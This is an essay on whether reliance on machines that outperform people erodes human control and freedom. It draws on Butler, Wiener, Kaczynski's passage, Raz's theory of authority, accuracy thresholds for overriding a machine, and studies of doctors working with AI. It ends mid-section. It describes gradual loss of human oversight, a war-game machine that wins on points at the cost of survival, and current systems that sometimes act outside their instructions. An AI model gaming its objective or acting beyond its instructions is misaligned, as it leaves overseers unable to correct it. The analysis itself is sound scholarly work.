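# Dependence on machines that outperform people: effects on power and personal freedom

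## The argument that dependence on intelligent machines ends human control

Writers since the nineteenth century have argued that people who rely on machines that outperform them will end up having to follow those machines, losing power and freedom without anyone having planned it. The argument starts from ordinary behaviour, such as driving to work with a navigation app. One day the app directs a driver off the main road and through a housing estate. She would rather stay on the main road, but she has ignored such routes before and sat in traffic, and the app uses speed data from thousands of other phones, which she cannot see. She sensibly follows the app. After some years of this, she no longer knows the back streets and has no map in the car, so when a route looks odd, she has nothing to check it against.

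Each morning the driver defers to the machine, adopting its answer in place of her own judgment. She becomes dependent on it only once she has lost both her knowledge of the streets and the map, because dependence means relying on a system for something one needs and could not readily get another way. Power here means the ability to settle what happens, including when someone else would prefer otherwise. Autonomy is the capacity to set one's own goals and guide one's actions by them. The driver still picks her destination, so she keeps most of her autonomy. She has given up a little power over the route, and it is not obvious who has gained it.

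The argument concerns what happens when people rely on machines for diagnosis, credit, hiring, power grids, military planning and eventually government, as they do for a commute, where little is at stake.

### The steps

No single author numbered the steps, but the texts discussed below supply these:

1. Machines come to make better decisions than people over a widening range of matters, so people delegate those decisions.
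2. The systems that people live by grow so complex that people can no longer make the necessary decisions themselves.
3. People who have stopped doing the work lose the skill, and institutions let go of the staff and procedures that could replace the machines.
4. Stopping the machines then costs more than anyone is willing to pay.
5. People must therefore accept the machines' decisions.
6. People who must accept decisions do not control them, so control over common affairs, and freedom in private life, pass out of human hands.

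The claims about delegation, complexity, lost skill and cost are predictions that evidence can support or undermine. "Must accept" and "do not control" are inferences from those predictions, and they depend on assumptions that the authors mostly left unstated. Unlike stories of robot revolt, the argument does not require machines to want anything. Recent writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a broad version of it, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and states as machines replace people in them.

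### Butler: servitude through comfort

Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that a mechanical kingdom was evolving alongside the animal and vegetable ones. He traced all machinery back to the lever and argued that usefulness to people drives the evolution of machines as natural selection drives that of animals. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be treated kindly.

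Butler's letter is mock-solemn. He signed it Cellarius and, in a footnote, identified a rudimentary organ at the bottom of a tobacco pipe. But later authors repeated its test for servitude in earnest. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately, then imagined the reply that this was impossible. If so, he wrote, people had already built something they could not destroy, and their servitude had begun.

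The test proves less than Butler claimed. People could not survive if they destroyed all their farms, but nobody concludes that farms govern them. Being unable to do without a thing shows dependence, while servitude also requires that the thing, or somebody behind it, steers what people do. Butler himself gave another reason for doubt. The machines in his letter rely on people to build, fuel and repair them, so each side could ruin the other. By his account, machines would stop needing people only if they could one day reproduce without help, a prospect he called very remote.

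Nine years later, Butler's *Erewhon*, a satirical novel set in a country that has given up machinery, described how people would experience the change. The novel quotes a fictional treatise on machines, whose writer expects most people to accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. They will get used to it, and "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". They will have no occasion to resist, because their desires will never openly clash with those of the machines.

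The treatise makes a strong case for acceptance, arguing that people would be far better off under the machines and that it would be foolish to envy their benefactors. The fictional author never disputes that people would be comfortable. But he recoils from the thought that anything could surpass his descendants, and he expects his countrymen to destroy three centuries of mechanical improvements rather than allow it. Butler thus separates two easily confused questions, whether people would live well under the machines and whether they would be their own masters.

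### Wiener: criticism that comes too late

Butler based his warning on steam engines, but some machines could learn by the time Norbert Wiener returned to it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He complained that the public dismissed Butler because they believed a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and concluded that people could always step in and correct it.

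Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest version of such a program scores each legal move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning version periodically stops to review the record of past games, works out which weights would best have distinguished wins from losses, and then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the program could clearly beat the person who had written it. He concluded that the makers of such machines do not have completely effective control over them. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program, rejected this conclusion in print the same year.

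Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried about the delay. He wrote that human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A driver who sees the wall too late hits it, no matter how good the brakes are. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Both are able to stop but don't find out in time that they need to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

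Wiener blamed the technique of programming for part of this ignorance. When a machine adjusts its own policy, its designer and operator no longer understand many of the steps by which it reaches a conclusion. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later made this a central complaint about large programs. In Butler's argument, people cannot stop the machines because they need them, but Wiener's also covers a machine that people could easily do without and may fail to stop because they do not know that it is going wrong.

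Wiener then compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, and also obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated the actions of less intelligent Roman masters, though he offered no historical evidence for this. The comparison holds even though a checkers program, unlike a slave, has no wishes of its own, because a master who always follows advice he cannot assess does whatever the adviser proposes.

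Wiener expected militaries to train learning machines on war games, since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He therefore warned that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose built into the machine is the one people really want. He did not think machines had overtaken people in general. He expected the brain to remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level would keep rising.

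Four years later Wiener put more of the blame on people. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said that machines taking over the earth was science fiction unless people chose to leave everything to them. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he added a less innocent motive. He wrote that some people, whom he called gadget worshipers, want to escape responsibility for a dangerous decision, and that they can shift it onto a device that seems objective but that nobody fully understands. He likened this to the custom of giving a firing squad some blank cartridges.

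If he was right, people may delegate decisions to machines that do not outperform them. An official may hand a decision to a machine that is no better at it than she is because people will then blame the machine instead of her, and improving the machine would not remove that motive. The numbered argument omits this motive because it assumes that people delegate only to get better results.

### The passage by Theodore Kaczynski

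The best-known version of the argument is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", which reached many readers through Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) in the magazine *Wired*. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which names Kaczynski as the author only on the next page.

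Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley before withdrawing to a cabin in Montana, according to the ABA Journal. Between 1978 and 1995 he murdered three people and injured 23 in 16 bomb attacks, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The passage comes from his manifesto, which *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published under duress in the hope of ending the attacks. His brother recognised the ideas and called the FBI. One of the bombs had gravely injured the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. Joy called the attacks murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but still found some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. That reasoning has to be judged on its steps, because the crimes are not evidence for or against it.

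Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Then either the machines make their own decisions without human oversight, or some people keep control of them. In the first case, he expects people to "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, without anyone deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. This happens because the machines' decisions bring better results and because society's problems keep getting more complex. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running may be beyond human ability. At that stage, he writes, the machines are in effective control, and turning them off would amount to suicide. People would keep formal authority (the recognised right to decide) but lose real authority (effective control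 over what is decided).

The strongest part of the argument is its account of how people drift into dependence. Each act of delegation makes sense on its own, nobody needs to be stupid or wicked, and there is no obvious point at which to stop. Objecting that humanity would never be foolish enough to hand over power therefore does not rebut this account.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Kaczynski moves from what "might easily" happen to what people "will" do without offering evidence for the change. He also names no standard for "better results". People who still set that standard keep an important kind of control, and he would need to explain how they lose it. Wiener was more careful here, since he saw that a machine can meet the criterion people chose for it and still ruin them.

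People who lack the skill to make a decision may still control whoever makes it. Patients who cannot perform surgery can change surgeons, and shareholders who cannot run an airline can dismiss its managers. They have this control because they can judge results, at least roughly, and because another surgeon or manager is available. Kaczynski's conclusion also requires that people be unable to judge the machines' results or have no rival system to turn to. He does not argue for either condition, though either may come true.

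The remark about suicide also wrongly treats "the machines" as a single thing that can only be turned off all at once. No modern city could give up electricity permanently, yet its inhabitants replace power stations, fine suppliers and rewrite the law on prices. Control mostly consists of changing parts, and the harm from stopping everything is a poor guide to the harm from changing one part. A defender of the passage can reply that the parts may become so entangled that nobody can change one alone. That is possible, and will be truer of some systems than others.

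In the other case Kaczynski considers, people keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls the large systems while the average person controls only a car and a personal computer. He thought this was already true in his own day, but he expected the elite to gain better techniques for controlling everyone else, and the masses to become superfluous once human work was no longer necessary. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. A kindly one might keep everybody fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, and send the dissatisfied for treatment. People in that last society might be happy, Kaczynski writes, but they would not be free, and would have the status of domestic animals, like the horses and dogs in Butler's comparison, except that their owners would be human rather than machines.

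The list is lurid, and it omits the possibility that large numbers of people keep control through votes, courts or ownership. Kaczynski asserts without argument that a few people control large systems. His premise about work is stronger. Rulers and owners have needed other people's labour, which has given those people the power to refuse. Machines that do the labour would weaken that power, whatever the character of the owners. The two cases can also occur together, because an elite may gradually come to depend on machines that it owns but understands no better than anyone else does.

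Joy did not take the dependence argument much further. He was most afraid of self-replication in engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, as the United States had done when it gave up biological weapons. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, was calmer. Asked about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seems to have meant this as reassurance, but in *Erewhon* the same observation explains how people fall into bondage to machines.

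### Bound by reason, by rule, or by lack of an alternative

Much depends on what "must" means in "people must accept the machines' decisions". Reason requires the driver to follow the app when it is right more often than she is and she knows nothing relevant that its data leave out. Nobody will stop her from taking the main road, but on average she will arrive later. But if she can see that a fallen tree blocks the road through the estate, she has good reason to override the app, meaning to act against its output.

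A delivery driver whose employer docks his pay for leaving the machine's route is bound by a rule. He may know the streets perfectly and see that a fallen tree blocks the way, but he will still lose pay if he turns round. The rule can apply even when the machine is wrong, and it lasts until whoever made it changes it.

Someone lost at night in a strange city, with no map and nobody to ask, will follow a machine's directions because she has no alternative. No one compels her, and she may even suspect that the route is bad. She lacks a fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that could do the work if the machine were off. Even with new evidence of the machine's errors, or permission to ignore its directions, she remains dependent on it until somebody rebuilds the fallback, which takes time and money.

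Kaczynski's passage starts with people who follow machines because the machines decide better and ends with people who follow them because they have no alternative, but it uses the same language of necessity for both. The argument fails without a link between the two conditions, since someone who follows a machine because it is better, and could stop tomorrow, has lost very little. The supposed link is that people who delegate lose their skills and abandon their fallbacks, so the argument depends heavily on whether delegation really has these effects. Rules can remove the alternative more directly, a possibility neither Butler nor Kaczynski considered. An employer can compel staff to follow a machine while they all still know how to do the job without it. Wiener's gadget worshipers are bound in none of these ways. They could override the machine and may have good reason to, but following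 it suits them.

### Where machines outperform people in October 2026

When these authors wrote, the claim that machines decide better was mostly a forecast. Wiener knew of a program that beat its author at checkers and others that played chess like a fair amateur, and friends in the field told him that master-level chess was 10 to 25 years away. As of October 2026, programs have outplayed every human at checkers, chess and Go for years. General-purpose AI systems, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data, outperform most people, and often specialists, on well-defined problems whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

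Kaczynski's starting assumption that machines do everything better than people does not hold in October 2026. The same general-purpose systems still state falsehoods as fluently as facts, go wrong on long assignments with loosely specified goals, and sometimes act outside their instructions. In the 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said computers were extremely good with well-presented data but no match for people on data that "haven't yet jelled". Computers can do far more now, but it is harder to tell where they fall short of people. A system may solve a difficult problem and then get a simple question about a document wrong, so success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next. The driver has good grounds for thinking that her app is usually right about traffic, but she would need separate grounds for trusting a machine about her health or her savings.

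## When following the machine is the better choice

A doctor and a program check the same X-rays for fractures. On past cases the doctor has been right 80 percent of the time and the program 90 percent. Today she sees a fracture and the program reports none. No rule requires her to accept its answer and she could do the work without it, so, leaving aside any legal consequences, her only reason to follow it is the evidence that it may be right. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the two are and on what else she knows about the patient.

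### The override rule

A doctor checks images for fractures with accuracy h, and a program does so with accuracy m. This example assumes that their errors are independent, so the doctor is equally likely to misread an image whether or not the program misread it. For simplicity, it also assumes that half the images show a fracture and that each reader is as accurate on images with fractures as on those without.

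When two answers to a yes/no question differ, exactly one of them is right. The machine is right and the person wrong in a share m(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share h(1 − m). Once they disagree, the odds that the machine is right are therefore:

m(1 − h) / (h(1 − m))

The program is right and the doctor wrong in 18 percent of cases, and the reverse is true in 8 percent. The program is therefore right in about 69 percent of their disagreements, so the doctor should defer to it if she has no other information.

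She may also know something that the X-ray does not show, such as that the patient flinches when she presses on one spot. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising odds from new evidence, overriding the program is the better choice only if such a flinch is more than 2.25 times as likely when the program is wrong as when it is right. Her verdict on the image does not by itself count towards this factor, because the formula already includes it. An unusually clear fracture line would count, because it makes this verdict more reliable than her average one.

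The factor climbs steeply as the machine improves. For a person who is right 80 percent of the time:

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Disagreements in which the person is right | Factor needed to override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 320 | 160 | 1 |
| 90% | 260 | 80 | 2.25 |
| 99% | 206 | 8 | 24.75 |

With the 99 percent machine, the doctor would have to override it in the right 8 cases out of 206. If she overrides it whenever she feels fairly sure, she will do more harm than good. Her skill is the same in every row of the table, but she has less reason to act on it as the machine improves. She also has less to gain, because settling every disagreement correctly would raise the accuracy of the 90 percent machine to 98 percent, but that of the 99 percent machine only to 99.8.

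For questions of this kind, the claim that people "must accept" the machines' decisions is well founded, even if people are hardworking and have kept their skills.

### What moves the threshold

Errors are seldom independent. A blurred image misleads both readers, and a program that learned from doctors' labels may have learned their mistakes. If b is the share of cases in which both are wrong, the factor becomes (1 − h − b) / (1 − m − b). If the errors of the doctor and the 90 percent program were independent, b would be 2 percent and the factor 2.25. If b is 8 percent, the factor rises to 6, which gives her more reason to defer. If b is 10 percent, she shares all of the program's errors, so she is never right when they disagree and should never override it. Shared errors also make the pair's agreement less reassuring for the patient. Fewer than 3 in 100 of the answers they agree on are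 wrong when b is 2 percent, but more than 9 in 100 are wrong when b is 8 percent.

Unusual cases can reverse the advice. Suppose the program is right on 95 percent of routine images but only 45 percent of unusual ones, and that one image in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. If the doctor is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds, the factor is 4.75 for routine images and about 0.2 for unusual ones. A factor below 1 means that she should keep to her own reading unless further evidence favours the program's. If she followed the program on routine images and her own reading on the rest, she would be right 93.5 percent of the time, more often than either alone. This works only if she can recognise unusual images and remains accurate on them.

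The harm each mistake causes also matters. If missing a fracture does ten times as much harm as putting a sound arm in plaster, the factor she needs to override a report of "no fracture" falls to a tenth of what it was, or 0.225 for the 90 percent program and about 2.5 for the 99 percent one. With the 90 percent program, she should treat the arm as broken based on her own reading. When that program reports a fracture and she sees none, the same difference in harm raises the factor to 22.5. The rarity of fractures has the opposite effect. If only one patient in eleven has a fracture, the odds are ten to one against a fracture before anyone looks at the image, which exactly cancels the tenfold difference in harm.

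### Whether people improve on a better machine

Only experiments can show whether people spot a machine's errors well enough to clear these thresholds. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The researchers measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

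On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one of the experiments, participants from the same pool used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every output. At classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. If the errors were independent, participants who settled every disagreement correctly would have reached about 88 percent on reviews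 and 95 percent on birds, so both tasks would have left room to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Participants managed this only on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

Most of those experiments used older AI that sorted or predicted things. The same team has since extended the work to generative AI, which produces text and images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes AI agents that find, screen and read new experiments and pool the results. The October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

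That shortfall is based on only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Part of it may be an artefact, since the higher of two close scores is likely to be high partly by luck. The team also checked its agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, two largely separate bodies of research show results in the same direction. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory.

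Medicine offers a closer test, with trained people and serious questions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They were randomly assigned to work with or without a large language model, a general-purpose AI system trained on text. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference well within chance. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

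Later results vary widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, doctors gained an average of 4.9 percentage points from using a model, but the plausible range for a new study was from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested a model alone, doctors using a model did not always do better than the model.

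Three experiments from 2026 show how much depends on who receives the help:

- *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a model named the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, against 32.4 percent for the rest. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85 percent of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did.
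- In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then diagnosed them again after seeing the suggestions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-career physicians rose from 42 to 69 percent and senior ones from 59 to 83. No control group took a second look without the model, so some of the gain may come from the second look.
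- *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found much less in radiology. Physicians who saw a model's standard answer did 5 percentage points better than a control group, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The large gains went to students and to physicians facing diseases they rarely see, where one would expect a machine to be furthest ahead. These gains show that following a good adviser helps people, but not that people add anything to its advice.

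Experiments on written cases also deny doctors their best chance to add something. The doctor and the model read the same text, so the doctor can't check the model's answer against signs seen in person, such as a patient flinching. Even the model's score when working alone depends on human work, because someone had already examined the patient, asked questions and chosen which findings to write down. The evidence therefore supports deferring to a better machine on a well-defined question once the facts have been gathered, but it gives much weaker support for removing the doctor altogether.

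### Raz and the duty to follow

If the doctor overrides the program on a hunch about a patient's arm, the patient bears the risk, so deferring to the program begins to look like a duty as well as good sense.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked out the best-known theory of when one party's directive binds another. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify letting someone else's will direct one's own. His answer is that authority is a service. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions for it:

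1. The subject acts better on the reasons she already has if she sets out to follow the directives than if she does not. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. On the matter at hand, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. This is the independence condition.
3. The directives come from an attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the subject. This is the dependence thesis.

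A directive that meets these conditions replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more reason for her to weigh.

The fracture program seems to meet the first condition, since the doctor already has reason to find the break and will find it more often by following the program. Raz would also deny that she surrenders her judgment by following it. He compared obeying an authority to relying on "technical devices", and held that people who do either remain self-reliant because their own judgment tells them to do so.

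Raz's independence condition makes an exception for choices that people have reason to make for themselves even when they will choose less well. They have this reason because they partly make their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. Suppose a program predicted better than a woman herself which of two men she would be happy with. She could sensibly read the prediction and still decide for herself, because a marriage she did not choose would lack part of what she wants from one. This reason would remain however much better the program's predictions were than hers. Raz's theory does not specify exactly where the exception begins, and people will disagree about whether it covers choosing a medical treatment or a child's school.

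Raz's claim that a directive replaces the subject's own weighing of reasons is harder to reconcile with the override rule, under which enough contrary evidence should always win. The hotel-review participants would have done better not to weigh the evidence at all, but this would not help the driver from the opening example, who can see a fallen tree across the app's route. Travis Quigley, writing about obedience to the state, argues that an automatic habit of obeying, which a person can still break, is likely to lead to better outcomes than refusing to consider contrary reasons at all. Such a habit also suits the use of machines, since a doctor can follow the program routinely and keep a short list of signs that make her stop and think.

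The doctor also needs to know that the program is reliable. In 2006 Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, because otherwise they follow the right authority only by luck. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest the opposite, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, treats the requirement as a weakness of the theory. If the requirement is correct, an accurate program that nobody has tested has no authority over her.

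Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that on Raz's account, subjects need not understand an authority's reasoning so long as they can assess its track record. Rost doubts that people could assess the track record of a machine far more capable than they are. Even with much less capable machines, this is difficult when results are slow to appear. Follow-up scans soon show whether a bone was broken, so a hospital can collect a thousand comparable cases, but a government that takes a machine's advice on pensions will wait decades to learn whether the advice was good.

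### Whether a machine can hold authority

Several philosophers would reject the argument at an earlier step, denying that a machine can oblige anyone to obey it. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. The fracture program's accuracy makes it a good theoretical authority, but does not obviously entitle it, or anyone behind it, to obedience.

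A human expert can also be worth following without having the authority to command. Owens notes in *What is the Problem with Authority* that patients often ought to take a doctor's advice, though "doctor's orders" is only a metaphor. McBride's *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011) discusses Stephen Darwall's dispute with Raz, in which Darwall objects that a person may do better by following an expert's directives without the expert gaining any right to his obedience.

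*The Nature of Authority* holds that only personal, rationally competent beings can issue authoritative directives. Raz's dependence thesis also casts doubt on whether a machine can have authority, because it is unclear whether a program that computes the most likely label tries to weigh anyone's reasons.

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, take the more permissive view that law does not require an intention behind its text, which the chatbot ChatGPT can produce without intending anything. In November 2023, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written a measure from his 49-word prompt. The city's 35-member council had already passed it, and he had kept its origin quiet because he thought his colleagues would otherwise refuse to vote on it. Rabanos and Spaić may be right about the text, but the measure bound the people of Porto Alegre only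 because their council had voted for it.

The doctor's duty does not depend on how this dispute ends. Nobody thinks a thermometer has authority, yet a nurse who ignores one and misses a fever has wronged the patient. People can be rationally required to act on a machine's output even if the machine has no right to command them. If people must obey a machine's output as they would an order, some person or institution has put its own authority behind it.

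### Accurate about what, and for whom

The case for deferring to a machine is weakest when it relies on the machine's average accuracy. We can see the danger in the program with 95 percent accuracy on routine images and 45 percent on unusual ones only because somebody measured the two separately. The hospital that bought it may have seen only the overall figure of 90 percent. A patient also belongs to many groups at once, by age, illness, medication and the make of the scanner. Most combinations have too few cases to measure accuracy, so the doctor must guess which value of m to use in the formula. People also tend to ask for advice when a case puzzles them, so the cases a machine receives may be harder than the ones its makers tested it on.

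She still has to take the average into account, and to overrule the program she needs a specific reason to think that it does worse on cases like this one, or that she does better. An overconfident doctor would also say that this case is different, and the hotel-review participants overruled an AI that was better than they were.

An accurate answer may also serve someone else's goals. The driver's app may be right about every travel time, and she may still have good reason to stay on the main road, because she would rather be five minutes late than drive through an estate where children play. The residents have their own view of the traffic the app sends them, and the company that runs it has commercial interests, even if they all agree on how long the route takes. Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority's directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.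 If a hospital tunes a system to shorten patients' stays, the system can predict every recovery correctly and still give a patient no reason to go home early, because its advice is not based on her reasons.

The gap between knowing more and being entitled to decide is wider in public decisions, because the people affected want different things. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that theorists writing about automated decisions often make a similar mistake, treating accuracy, expertise or efficiency as if it showed that those in control were entitled to decide. If a machine forecasts the effects of a tax better than any treasury, legislators have good reason to believe its forecast, but they still have to decide who should pay.

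Patients trust doctors without checking every decision. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) attributes this partly to doctors and patients wanting the same thing in a well-run health system, and observes that such shared interests are often absent when institutions exercise power through computational systems. Making a system more accurate does not create shared interests. If a hospital's system is designed to shorten stays at patients' expense, a more accurate version may simply be better at discharging them early.

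## What changes when people cannot understand the machine

A system is opaque when people cannot find out, or cannot understand, why it gives the output it does. They then have to accept or reject the output without being able to judge the reasons for it. For example, a patient can object to a discharge system that favours short stays only if somebody finds out that it does.

### Why people cannot see the reasons

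*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, gives three reasons people cannot understand a machine: secrecy, lack of training and the structure of learned models. In the case of secrecy, the company behind the discharge system may know exactly which outcomes the system rewards but refuse to tell the hospital, to protect its business or to stop people gaming the system. A contract, an inspector or a court could force the company to disclose them.

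Lack of training is a different obstacle. Even if the company published every line of the program, most patients and doctors could not read it. But they could hire someone who can, as people hire an accountant to read a balance sheet.

Even experts cannot follow how a learned model reaches its results. Nobody writes the rule that a modern fracture-detection program uses to tell a break from a shadow. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the program's outputs match the labels on past images. The engineers can print out all of those numbers and still not know why the program reported a fracture in a particular image. Burrell described this as a mismatch between mathematics in very many dimensions and the way people reason.

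When decisions come too fast or in too large a number, people can miss reasons that would be clear if they had time to look. An official who signs off 2,000 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Wiener's worry about criticism that comes too late applies to her even if every decision comes with a good explanation.

Which of these obstacles is present matters because each keeps different people from understanding the system. Secrecy gives the company an advantage over the hospital. But if the system is opaque because no one can interpret its learned numbers, the company doesn't know the reasons for its decisions either, and may unknowingly be selling a system that sends the wrong patients home. A legal right to an explanation is therefore most useful when the company has an explanation to give.

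### How reliance becomes trust

Large programs were hard to understand long before machines learned from data. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. Teams had built them up over years, and many of the programmers had since left. These systems had started as aids to people's decisions, but their users no longer understood them and could not do without them. According to Weizenbaum, nobody could know the criteria behind a decision, and nobody dared to change those criteria, because altering a program that no one understands may break all of it.

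*The Limits of Computation* quotes a complaint from a 1972 article that people faced with a machine they cannot understand have "no theory with which one can agree or disagree", and so no basis for challenging it. That is too strong when the machine's mistakes later come to light. A patient whose fracture was missed can complain without knowing how the program works. But when a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. No result can prove the refusal wrong, so she could only challenge it by disputing the reasons for it.

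Rosenberg (1980) made trust the central problem of *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT. Rosenberg argued that people who use the output of a large, complex system often must either do the work the computer should be doing or accept the output uncritically. Doing the work themselves would defeat the purpose of having a computer, so they accept the output, and in Rosenberg's view their reliance becomes unjustified trust.

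Suppose the fracture program is right on 900 of 1,000 images and gives no reasons. A doctor who has only its answers knows that about 100 are wrong, but she cannot tell which. She has the same grounds for accepting every answer, so she accepts them all, including the 100 mistakes.

Now suppose the program also shows which part of the image its answer depends on. The doctor notices a problem with 60 of the 100 wrong answers, for example that the program relied on the edge of a splint. She also doubts 45 of the 900 right answers. If she sends all 105 patients for a more precise scan that gives the correct answer, 40 mistakes remain instead of 100.

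The program's reasons help her because they look bad 60 percent of the time when it is wrong and only 5 percent of the time when it is right. If they looked equally convincing in both cases, she could not use them to judge whether the program was right, though she might well feel better informed.

Rosenberg's word "unjustified" does not fit every case. A hospital that has checked the program's answers on a thousand images has good grounds for trusting it on average. Some opaque programs report how confident they are, and if their low-confidence answers really are wrong more often, the doctor knows which ones to check without knowing how the program reached them. She may also have her own evidence, such as a patient who flinches. Opacity is worst for someone who has no test results, confidence scores or evidence of their own. An explanation would also do little for such a person, because someone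 who never learned to read an X-ray would not know what a highlighted splint means.

Rosenberg was at least as worried about people who misunderstand what a system is for. She wrote that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on who is asking and for what purpose, so incomprehensibility is not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but very hard to understand for the analysts who have to modify it.

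Users can also misunderstand a system that its programmers understand. Suppose a school authority buys a program to find its best teachers, and the program ranks them by their pupils' test scores because scores were easy to encode. The programmers understand every line of the code, but a head teacher who takes the ranking as a measure of good teaching does not understand the system. Reading the code would not necessarily correct her mistake. Rosenberg calls such a system functionally incomprehensible, meaning that its users cannot understand it in relation to the problem they believe it solves.

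Weizenbaum held that even huge systems can be comprehensible if they are models of very robust theories, according to a passage that *The Limits of Computation* takes from Rosenberg's thesis. An astronomer cannot follow every step of a program that predicts eclipses, but she knows the laws of motion behind it, and if it predicted a solar eclipse at full moon she would know it was wrong. Officials have no theory that good for identifying fraudulent benefit claims, and people often turn to learned models in cases like this, where they lack such a theory.

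### Checking an answer without understanding it

People can sometimes confirm that a machine's answer is right without knowing how the machine reached it. If a machine factors 8,633 into 89 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, even if the machine's method is completely opaque.

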